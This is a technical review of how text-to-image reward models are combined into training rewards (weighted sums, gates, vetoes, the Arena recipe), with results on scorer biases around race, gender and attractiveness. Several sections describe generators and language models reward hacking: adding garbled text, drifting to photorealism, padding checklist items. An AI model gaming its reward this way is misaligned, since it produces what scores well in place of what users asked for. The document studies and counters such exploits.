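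The result also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Some developers record only which option the majority chose in each pair, not the size of the majority. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the scorer then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so vivid wins. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% falsely ranked muted last, muted's Borda count would drop to 45% and vivid would win.

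Pairwise choices also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. The high-income users slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. No method can always recover people's average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons alone.

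A max-min rule would instead choose the option that is best for the least satisfied group. It might favour a muted image that everyone accepts over a vivid one that most people love and the rest reject. But the rule requires knowing who belongs to which group and how satisfied they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues test a related rule that doesn't need this information. Their scorer predicts a range of possible scores for each output, and the developer optimises a value near the bottom of that range. In a language-model test, an ordinary scorer rated the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

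Another alternative, Nash learning, optimises pairwise preferences directly instead of first turning them into a score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) finds that it has the best worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction, while standard methods can do much worse. However, it wouldn't help the 40% in the first example. With only two styles, vivid beats plain by majority, so Nash learning would also produce only vivid images.

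### Weights as votes between groups of raters

If only 30% of a second scorer's raters prefer the vivid style, that scorer gives the vivid image a lead of $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85. With equal weights, the two scorers' leads add up to −0.44, so training now favours plain images. It favours vivid images again only if the first scorer has more than about 2.1 times the weight of the second.

The weights also determine how much each of the two groups of raters influences the combined score. A developer who chose them only to match the scorers' units has therefore also decided which group's preferences prevail when the two disagree.

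A weighted sum can give individual annotators very unequal influence. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) lists 57 annotators for HPSv2's dataset, while PickScore's training data came from 4,375 users. If both scorers have the same influence on the mixture, an average HPSv2 annotator counts about 77 times as much as an average PickScore user.

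The groups also answered different questions. PickScore's users chose the image they liked, ImageReward's annotators followed set criteria, and HPSv2's instructions combined personal taste with prompt match and image quality. The weights also determine how much each question counts.

Some annotator groups leave out many kinds of people. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that almost 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and training used only image pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules reduce noise, but they also exclude images that divide opinion and people with unusual tastes.

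Annotators' age may affect which images a scorer favours. When Maerten and colleagues optimised images for different age groups, those for younger people were consistently more saturated. The finding relies on a model's predictions of taste, though, so it isn't direct evidence that HPSv3's young annotators made that scorer favour strong colours.

### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested whether optimising an image for a scorer changes a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt mentions neither. They used ReNO with three one-step generators and optimised for one scorer at a time. They first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then ran ReNO and compared the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

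To classify the images, they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the portraits for each of eight groups and assigned every generated image to the closest average. They considered classifying the images by skin tone instead, but the estimates changed too much with lighting and ignored features such as hair texture.

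The table shows how often the classification changed to White. The control reward, "fine detail", depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image.

| Scorer | Black to White, score raised | Black to White, score lowered | Asian to White, score raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 23.6% | 93.2% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 21.3% | 83.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 8.2% | 40.1% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 20.6% | 30.6% |
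| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine detail (control) | 10.4% | 7.8% | 15.0% |

The unusual starting noise might have been unstable, so that any optimisation would return the picture to the generator's usual output. This instability can't explain most of the effect for HPS and ImageReward, because far fewer images changed when the search lowered these scores or used the control. The classifier is a weaker point because it uses a CLIP model, and optimisation may sometimes change an image's CLIP vector more than its appearance to people.

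A separate test used prompts that specified gender, such as "full body photo of a female person". An automatic classifier checked whether the images were safe for work. Optimising PickScore raised the share of unsafe images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The proportion of the visible body that was bare skin, excluding the face, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

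Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test mixtures, but their results suggest that ReNO's usual weights would probably still turn many Black subjects White, because ImageReward and HPSv2 dominate the mixture. PickScore contributes little, so its sexualising effect should be weaker than when it is optimised alone. Giving PickScore more weight could reduce the changes of race but increase the sexualisation.

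The biases of HPS and ImageReward are unlikely to cancel out. On matched images that differed mainly in race and gender, both ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest".

### When the prompt asks for something unattractive

Scorers can also override explicit instructions in a prompt. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the PixArt-α generator, the faces' average attractiveness, as rated by a separate network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images had become less faithful to the prompt.

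This bias probably began with the raters. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They gave higher ranks to faces they found attractive, even among the real photographs. The effect was weaker when they were asked to rank by image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

The scorers favour attractive faces to different degrees. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. The edits may have changed other features too, but HPSv3 also favoured attractive faces in real photographs. A mixture of PickScore and HPSv2.1 would therefore reinforce the bias, while more weight on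 ImageReward could reduce it.

They also tried to correct the scores by subtracting an amount that depends on how attractive the face is. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this lowered the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction relies on another network trained on people's ratings of faces, so it adds the tastes of another group of raters.

Guo and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts. They took 300 ordinary image captions and used a language model to add features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. They gave each scorer the new prompt and two images, one made from the original caption and one from the new prompt. To determine which image fitted the new prompt better, they used a large vision-language model that agreed closely with human ratings.

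| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting image |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP did best, so the preference scorers' mistakes come mainly from training on human preferences rather than from an inability to understand the prompts. HPSv3, one of the newest of these scorers, chose the wrong image more often than the right one.

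Guo and colleagues also tested a mixture, using the version of FLUX that Xue and colleagues had trained on HPSv2.1 plus CLIP. For about 64% of the new prompts, the image this model made from the new prompt fitted that prompt no better than the image it made from the original caption. The untrained FLUX did significantly better. The trained model also did poorly on negative emotions. On a BLIP-based measure of how well a face showed the requested emotion, it scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry ones, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for the untrained model.

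Adding CLIP to keep images faithful to the prompt therefore wasn't enough. It may still have helped, but there was no model trained on HPSv2.1 alone to compare against.

### Too much detail for the scorer?

A different complaint is that scorers undervalue images with more detail than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe this as a paradox in scorers built on CLIP and BLIP, including PickScore and ImageReward. They approximate the CLIP score of an image $v$ and a text $t$ as

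$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)\big)}},$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ the information that the image and text share, and $I(v \mid t)$ what the image adds. Suppose the text contains 1 unit of information. An image that shares 0.9 units and adds 1.1 scores about 0.64. A richer image that shares the full unit but adds 3 scores only 0.50, although it shows more of what the prompt asked for. The formula is an analogy and not a derivation of how CLIP works, but it explains the concern.

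To test it, they had a language model expand 360,000 prompts and generated a detailed image from each expanded prompt. They labelled each new image as better than both images in an existing pair from PickScore's data. The scorers, given the original short prompts, varied widely in how often they agreed with these labels.

| Scorer | Detailed image over the one people preferred | People's preferred image over the rejected one |
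|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| ICT | 100% | 64.7% |
| HP | 100% | 65.0% |

All four existing scorers favoured the detailed image more often than not, so the paradox affects many images but isn't the general rule.

ICT and HP are the proposed replacements. ICT is a CLIP model trained to measure how much of the prompt's content appears in an image. Its training labels stop rising once an ordinary CLIP score passes a threshold, and the detailed images always get the maximum label of 1, so the labels do not penalize extra detail. HP does not use the prompt and is trained to rank the detailed image first, the preferred image second and the rejected image last. The two scores can also be multiplied.

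The perfect results in the first column are weak evidence of better judgement. Ba and colleagues assigned the top rank to every detailed image themselves, and both new scorers, ICT and HP, trained on images made the same way, so the scorers may simply have learned to recognise such images. On the pairs that people had judged, ICT and HP did about ten points worse than PickScore. Their high overall accuracies combine all these comparisons and so depend heavily on the assigned ranks.

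ICT and HP also introduce their designers' preference for more detail into a mixture. HP doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score can't account for a request for a plain picture.

### Scorers for individuals

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, keep the weighted sum but give each person their own weights. They train a network to score images on 50 visual dimensions, then fit a user's weights to that user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry model. They tested this on 631 people from PickScore's dataset, holding back 50 of each person's choices. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of these choices, compared with 69.5% for one shared set. The advantage was at least 5.5 percentage points even for people with only 11 to 20 choices to fit.

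They also used the personal scores to search for better starting noise. GPT-5.5 chose the resulting images over ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons, but it judged them from a profile of each user's past choices, and the users didn't rate the images.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers a user's criteria from a few example choices, states those criteria in words and uses them to judge new images. The model needs no further training for each user.

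Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings from real users, with 15 people rating each image, and trained a scorer whose output depends on the user. They then rewrote prompts to raise the score for particular people and compared the results in 7,650 pairwise choices. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a higher number means more wins.

| Images optimised for | Elo rating |
|---|---|
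| The person choosing, with the personal scorer | 1065 |
| Other people, with the personal scorer | 1038 |
| Nothing (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, an image-quality scorer | 922 |

Personalisation helped only a little. Images made for a particular user led images made for other people by 27 points, which means the user would choose them about 54% of the time. Images made for other people led those optimised for HPSv3 by 79 points, so most of the improvement over HPSv3 came from a better scorer, not from matching it to the individual. On pairs where two users had opposite preferences, the scorer was right only 61% of the time for users in its training data and 55% for new ones, when guessing would give 50%.

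### The case for a shared default

Most prompts leave many choices open, so the model has to make them. In the first example, a model that knows nothing about the user can satisfy 60% of people by making every image vivid. Choosing the style at random in the raters' 60:40 ratio would satisfy only 52%, because many people would get the style they don't want. The shared weights of Bai and colleagues also predicted almost 70% of choices, so people's tastes overlap enough to make a common default useful.

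A default can also be a starting point for personal weights. Bai and colleagues write a user's weights as $\lambda_u = G + b_u$, where $G$ is the default shared by everyone and $b_u$ is the user's deviation from it. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small unless the user's choices give clear evidence of a larger deviation, so someone with little history gets weights close to the default.

Guo and colleagues accept that a model may follow general taste by default, but object when it overrides an explicit request. A fixed mixture favors attractive images just as strongly when the user asks for an ugly picture as when the user leaves the style open. They found that Nano Banana, a Google image model, could produce both polished images and deliberately unattractive ones, so a model can have a useful default and still follow requests for something else.

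## Do gates and vetoes work better than a plain sum?

A gate switches a reward on only when some condition holds, and a veto cancels a reward when an image breaks a rule. Both can select images that no set of weights can. In the earlier three-image example, a weighted sum never selected C, the only image with at least 0.4 for both faithfulness and aesthetics. If any image with either score below 0.4 gets a reward of 0, A and B drop to 0 and C keeps its sum of 0.5. C's advantage in group-relative training then rises from −1.41 to 1.41, so training favours it.

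However, if every image in a group falls below a strict threshold, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, while a sum would still give the better ones higher scores.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, also tried a gate on the mathematics task described earlier, where modest cuts to the length reward's weight had little effect. They gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gate made the weights more useful too, because each cut to the length reward's weight now loosened the limit a little further.

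### The parts of the Arena recipe

The main test on images is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, an October 2026 study from UCLA and Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between AI models' outputs. Its recipe combines a preference scorer, two checklists and a set of detectors for known exploits.

The preference scorer is a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on about 5 million leaderboard votes on images from more than 100 generators. The Arena team repeated most of the experiments with PickScore instead.

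The faithfulness checklist measures whether an image contains what the prompt asks for. Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions are whether there is a cat, whether it is red, whether there is a chair, whether the chair is blue and whether the cat is sitting on it. If there is no cat, the questions about its colour and position automatically count as "no". A missing cat therefore results in three "no" answers out of five, while a cat of the wrong colour results in one.

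This rule is a gate inside the checklist. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested the rule on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A model trained with it beat one trained without it in 54.2% of comparisons.

Apart from this rule, the checklist is itself a sum with equal weights. An image that gets 17 of 18 questions right scores 0.94, even if the missing detail is the one the user cared about most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in checklists for language models, where a model can raise its score by satisfying easy items instead of the one that matters. To fix this, it groups related items and gives little credit for a group until all of its items hold.

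A checklist of things that should be present also encourages a model to add too much. One of the study's prompts asks for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which makes the toy easier to recognise but contradicts the prompt.

Language models respond to such checklists in a similar way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on checklists that gave 90.2% of their weight to material that should be present. Its answers became more complete but much less concise. A judge that used the checklists preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%.

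The Arena recipe therefore has an additions checklist for things that should be absent. For example, it covers whether the background is plain when the prompt says so, and whether the image is free of prominent objects that nobody requested.

### Why one weight can't suit every prompt

Whether an unrequested detail is a fault depends on the prompt. In the Arena team's example, "create an image of a country road in an Impressionist style", a woman on the road or flowers beside it would be a reasonable creative choice. For another of their prompts, "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", any scenery would be a mistake.

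Suppose that, for both prompts, an added detail raises the standardised preference score by 0.8 and lowers the standardised additions score by 1. If preference has a weight of 1, the additions weight must be below 0.8 to allow the detail for the country road and above 0.8 to discourage it for the spaceship, so no fixed weight works for both prompts.

The gate solves this by changing the weight with the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the additions checklist counts only for strict prompts, which make up 31% of the total. Let $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{add}}$ be the standardised scores, and let $g$ be 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. Without the detectors, the reward is

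$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{add}}.$$

Gemini's labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched Gemini's for 89.5% of them. They labelled 122 prompts as strict, and Gemini missed 22 of those.

For any one prompt, the gated reward is still a plain sum with fixed weights of 1. These equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the recipe standardises each score over a batch of many prompts, while training compares images within one prompt. Suppose differences in prompt difficulty account for three quarters of the variance in faithfulness but only one quarter of the variance in preference. Within a prompt, the variance is then 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.75 for preference. If the two scores are uncorrelated, preference accounts for 75% of the variance in their sum.

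### How the veto works

The detectors came from an audit of 205 failures by a model trained on the reward above, in which the Arena team found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt requested another style, such as a storybook illustration. One detector looks for garbled text in the image. The other compares the image with one that the base model made from the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from a single picture. A separate gate turns the photorealism detector off when the user wants a photograph.

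Let $v$ be 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The preference score becomes

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v \max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0).$$

If an image is flagged, a preference score of 3 drops to 0, while a score of −1 stays at −1. An image without an exploit gets no bonus.

The alternative is to add the detectors to the sum as another term, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward. If half the images in a batch contain an exploit, a standardised pass-or-fail score puts clean images 2 points ahead of flagged ones. An exploit that raises an image's preference score from 0.5 to 3 gains 2.5 points and loses 2, so it still increases the total reward by 0.5. If only 1% of images contain the exploit, the gap grows to about 10 points and can outweigh all the other terms in the reward. The veto avoids both problems because its penalty always equals the positive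 preference score it cancels.

An added term also rewards images that pass the detectors, however bad they look. Under the veto, an image that passes but has a below-average preference score has no advantage over a flagged one with the same score, so a model can't gain by making dull pictures that pass.

The formula can miss exploits because it sets zero at the average for the whole batch, and Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts needn't share a zero. If all the images for one prompt have preference scores between −1.5 and −0.2, the veto changes nothing, even if the image at −0.2 scores highest because of an exploit. Subtracting each prompt's own average before applying the veto would fix this.

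### From the reward to the update

The recipe trains with the algorithm from *DiffusionNFT*. It subtracts the average reward for the prompt from $R$, divides by the standard deviation of the batch to get an advantage $A$, and converts this to a weight between 0 and 1:

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}(A/5,\,-1,\,1).$$

Let $u$ be the direction that leads from the generated image to noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ the direction predicted by the model that generated it, and $v_\theta$ the prediction of the model in training. With the study's settings, the loss is

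$$q\,\lVert v_\theta - u\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert 2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta - u\rVert^2.$$

Setting its derivative to zero shows which prediction would be best if this image were the only one:

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(A/5,\,-1,\,1)\,(u - v_{\text{old}}).$$

An image with an advantage of 1 therefore moves the prediction a fifth of the way toward itself, and an image with an advantage of −1 moves it the same distance away. An average image has no effect.

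### Results on FLUX.2-dev

The Arena team trained FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 prompts from real users, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained model's images with the original model's, and GPT-5.4 judged the same images as a check. In the table, a value above 0.5 means the judge preferred the trained model. The last column uses 791 public prompts that were not used for training or for choosing checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training).

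| Reward | Gemini, Arena scorer | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena scorer | GPT-5.4, PickScore | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore + HPSv2 + CLIPScore, in stages | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.396 | 0.396 | – |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| Preference + faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 | 0.556 |
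| The same + additions checklist, all prompts | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| The same + additions checklist, strict prompts (first stage) | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
| First stage + detectors as an added term | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 | 0.467 |
| First stage + veto, all prompts | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.500 | 0.552 | – |
| First stage + veto, relevant prompts (second stage) | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.563 |
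| First and second stages merged | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 | 0.601 |

The first two rows used neither preference scorer as an alternative to the other, so each repeats one run's results across the paired columns.

The mixture in the top row follows the staged recipe from *DiffusionNFT*, including its GenEval and text-reading rewards. That recipe improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it made FLUX.2-dev worse in 71% of Gemini's comparisons. This fits Ba, Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why scores conflict more in stronger models. The result provides little evidence about gates, though, because the mixture also used older scorers and different training prompts.

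The quality of the preference scorer mattered more than the gate. When the Arena team trained their scorer on only about 10,000 votes and kept the rest of the first-stage reward unchanged, the win rate was 0.537. With all the votes it was 0.642, a gain almost three times as large as that from switching on the gate.

Each run behind these figures uses one random seed, so the differences between runs partly reflect chance. The Arena team also tested five checkpoints per run and reported the one with the highest win rate, as judged by Gemini, on the same 1,000 prompts. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would inflate the result by about 1.5 points. This affects every run, so it distorts comparisons between runs less than the win rates themselves.

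The main judge may also not be independent enough of the reward, because Gemini models wrote the checklist questions and labelled the prompts, and a Gemini model judged the images. GPT-5.4, a more independent judge, gave the merged model only 0.572 with the Arena scorer.

### Does the gate help?

Gating the additions checklist so that it applied only to strict prompts gave a higher win rate in every column than applying it to all prompts. With the Arena scorer, the win rate rose from 0.605 to 0.642 under Gemini but only from 0.556 to 0.561 under GPT-5.4. The gain was larger with PickScore. Without the gate, the model tended to remove harmless background detail, and in one case it left a flat white field.

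Much of the gate's benefit comes from limiting the damage that the additions checklist does elsewhere. Compared with leaving the checklist out, the gated version gained 5.3 points in the first column, 7.4 in the fourth and less than one in each of the others. The study reports that the first-stage recipe gained 7.1 and 4.9 points over preference plus faithfulness under Gemini, but those figures match the merged model. The first-stage gains are 5.3 and 0.4.

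### Does the veto help?

The veto beats an added term by 9 to 17 points across the first four columns. This is the most consistent result in the study, but it compares the veto only with an added term whose weight is 1. A smaller weight might have done less harm.

However, the veto brought no overall gain over using no detectors. Under Gemini, the win rate fell slightly with both preference scorers. When the Arena team repeated the PickScore runs with only 1,000 training prompts, the veto raised the win rate from 0.566 to 0.584 under Gemini but lowered it from 0.555 to 0.510 under GPT-5.4.

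The detectors may still have reduced the exploits they targeted. Clean text was the reason for 9% of the second-stage model's wins, compared with 3% of the first-stage model's. But win rates don't show how often each exploit occurred, and counting cases of garbled text and photorealistic drift before and after would test this more directly.

Under Gemini, restricting the veto to relevant prompts raised the win rate from 0.559 to 0.635 with Arena's own preference scorer but made almost no difference with PickScore. The study's text reports gains with the Arena scorer of 10.9 points under Gemini and 9.4 under GPT-5.4, but the win rates in its results table give gains of only 7.6 and 6.7 points.

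### Exploits that nobody has seen yet

The detectors cover only the two exploits found in the audit, so a model can still learn others. The checklists have similar gaps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can exploit a checklist even when the judge answers every question correctly, because the list omits some kinds of failure.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, update the rules during training instead. They work with language models. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the high score comes from a loophole, the judge rewrites the rule or adds a new one that forbids the trick. An answer that breaks any of the added rules gets a reward of zero:

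$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_j s_j,$$

where $r$ is the share of checklist items satisfied and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer obeys added rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is harsher than the Arena veto, under which a flagged image keeps its points for faithfulness. If an image scores 2 on preference and 1 on faithfulness, the Arena veto lowers its reward from 3 to 1, which may still be above the average for its prompt.

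In tests by Li and colleagues, CARE was the only method whose win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers kept rising throughout 300 training steps. CARE needs a trustworthy reference answer for each prompt. Such a reference may be harder to provide for open-ended image prompts, since a good picture of a country road can look very different from the reference.

### Merging the two models

The best results came from averaging the first- and second-stage models. Both runs froze FLUX.2-dev's original parameters and trained a small set of additional ones, so the merged model applies each run's changes at half strength. Rewarded soups also averages models, but it trains each one on a single scorer, while each model here trained on a full reward.

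The Arena team attributes the gain to the models' different strengths. Of the 1,000 prompts, the first-stage model clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the second-stage model on 234. Both lost on 92, which is more than the 48 or so expected if their losses were unrelated. But more than half of each model's losses were on prompts where the other did not clearly lose.

Merging two checkpoints from the second-stage run gave 0.644 with the Arena scorer and 0.561 with PickScore under Gemini, compared with 0.660 and 0.626 for merging the two stages. The two merges also used slightly different arithmetic with the Arena scorer, but with PickScore the method was the same and the gap was larger, which supports the explanation. Merging two first-stage runs with different random seeds would show whether the detectors matter or whether any two separate runs would work as well.

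### Human votes and Ideogram-4

The strongest evidence for the whole recipe comes from Arena's live leaderboard, where people compared images without knowing which model had made them. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1190 after the first stage and to 1202 after merging. The 69-point gain means that people would choose the merged model over the original about 60% of the time. The margins of error are 14 points for the original and 13 for the merged model, so the overall gain is clear, but the 12 points from merging could be chance.

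The Arena team repeated the first stage on Ideogram-4, which was already the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to beating the original about 53% of the time. Post-training had damaged the model's ability to write text, so every run also included a reward for legible text.

With Gemini as the judge, training Ideogram-4 on the Arena scorer and this text reward gave a win rate of only 0.266. Adding the faithfulness checklist raised it to 0.401, and then adding the gated additions checklist raised it to 0.553. With PickScore as the judge, the gated checklist added only 1.3 points, from 0.524 to 0.537. The Arena team saw no clear exploits in the first-stage model and didn't try the veto. They also didn't test the additions checklist without its gate, so the Ideogram-4 results support the choice of rewards more than the way of combining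 them.

The live votes have the same limit, because they compare models trained with the finished recipe to the untrained models and include no model trained on a plain sum.

### A direct test of the plain sum

According to the study's abstract, a naive weighted average works poorly, but none of the study's runs adds the raw scores of the same parts or tunes their weights. The closest comparison is the run that applies the additions checklist to every prompt, because its reward is a plain sum of three standardised scores. It reached 0.605 under Gemini, compared with 0.642 for the gated version. Preference plus faithfulness is also a plain sum, and it came within one point of the gated version on the 791 other prompts.

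Ban and colleagues tested a raw sum in an appendix to their earlier study. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and the faithfulness checklist, each with a weight of 1, and either added the raw scores or standardised them first. The standardised version won 51.3% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

On faithfulness alone, the raw sum won 57.2% of the time. The checklist's scores probably varied more than PickScore's and so influenced the raw sum more. The faithfulness figure is less certain than the overall one because a keyword search extracted it from the judge's written reasoning and couldn't classify 30% to 40% of the judgements.

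The choice of rewards made a much larger difference. Ban and colleagues also trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with weights chosen to balance their scales. That model won only 38.2% of comparisons with the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the same mixture roughly tied with the untrained FLUX.1-dev, at 51.0%. Human voters preferred the model trained on PickScore and the checklist to the one trained on the four-scorer sum in 70.2% of 242 votes, and to the one trained on PickScore alone in 56.2% of 274 votes.

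### Weights that change with the prompt

A gate allows only two weights, 0 and 1, but a scorer can also choose weights in between for each prompt. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, train a vision-language model to do this. Given a prompt and two images, it writes a short list of criteria, assigns each criterion $i$ a weight $w_i$, and scores both images from 0 to 4 on each. An image's total is

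$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

For a realistic scene, the model might put most of the weight on physical plausibility, and for a fantasy scene it might put more on originality. It learned to set the weights from examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was told which image people had preferred and wrote criteria to explain the choice. Kan and colleagues discarded any example whose weighted total favoured the other image. Later reinforcement learning improved the scores but kept the criteria and weights from the examples fixed.

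The larger version of RubricRM matched the preferred choice in 72.0% of pairs on one benchmark and 74.1% on another. These figures measure how well it judges existing images. They don't show whether a generator trained on its scores would learn to exploit them, or how much of the accuracy comes from changing the weights.

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a more flexible scorer. It always evaluates prompt match, visual quality and aesthetics, then selects more specific criteria under each one and can add new categories when the prompt requires them. It doesn't give the criteria explicit weights, which makes its trade-offs harder for a developer to inspect or correct.

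RubricRM's weights are visible, but its total is still a weighted sum. If a prompt asks for exactly four lamps and the count has a weight of 0.6, a picture of five lamps can still earn up to 1.6 of the 4 points from the other criteria. A gate on the count could reduce its total to zero.
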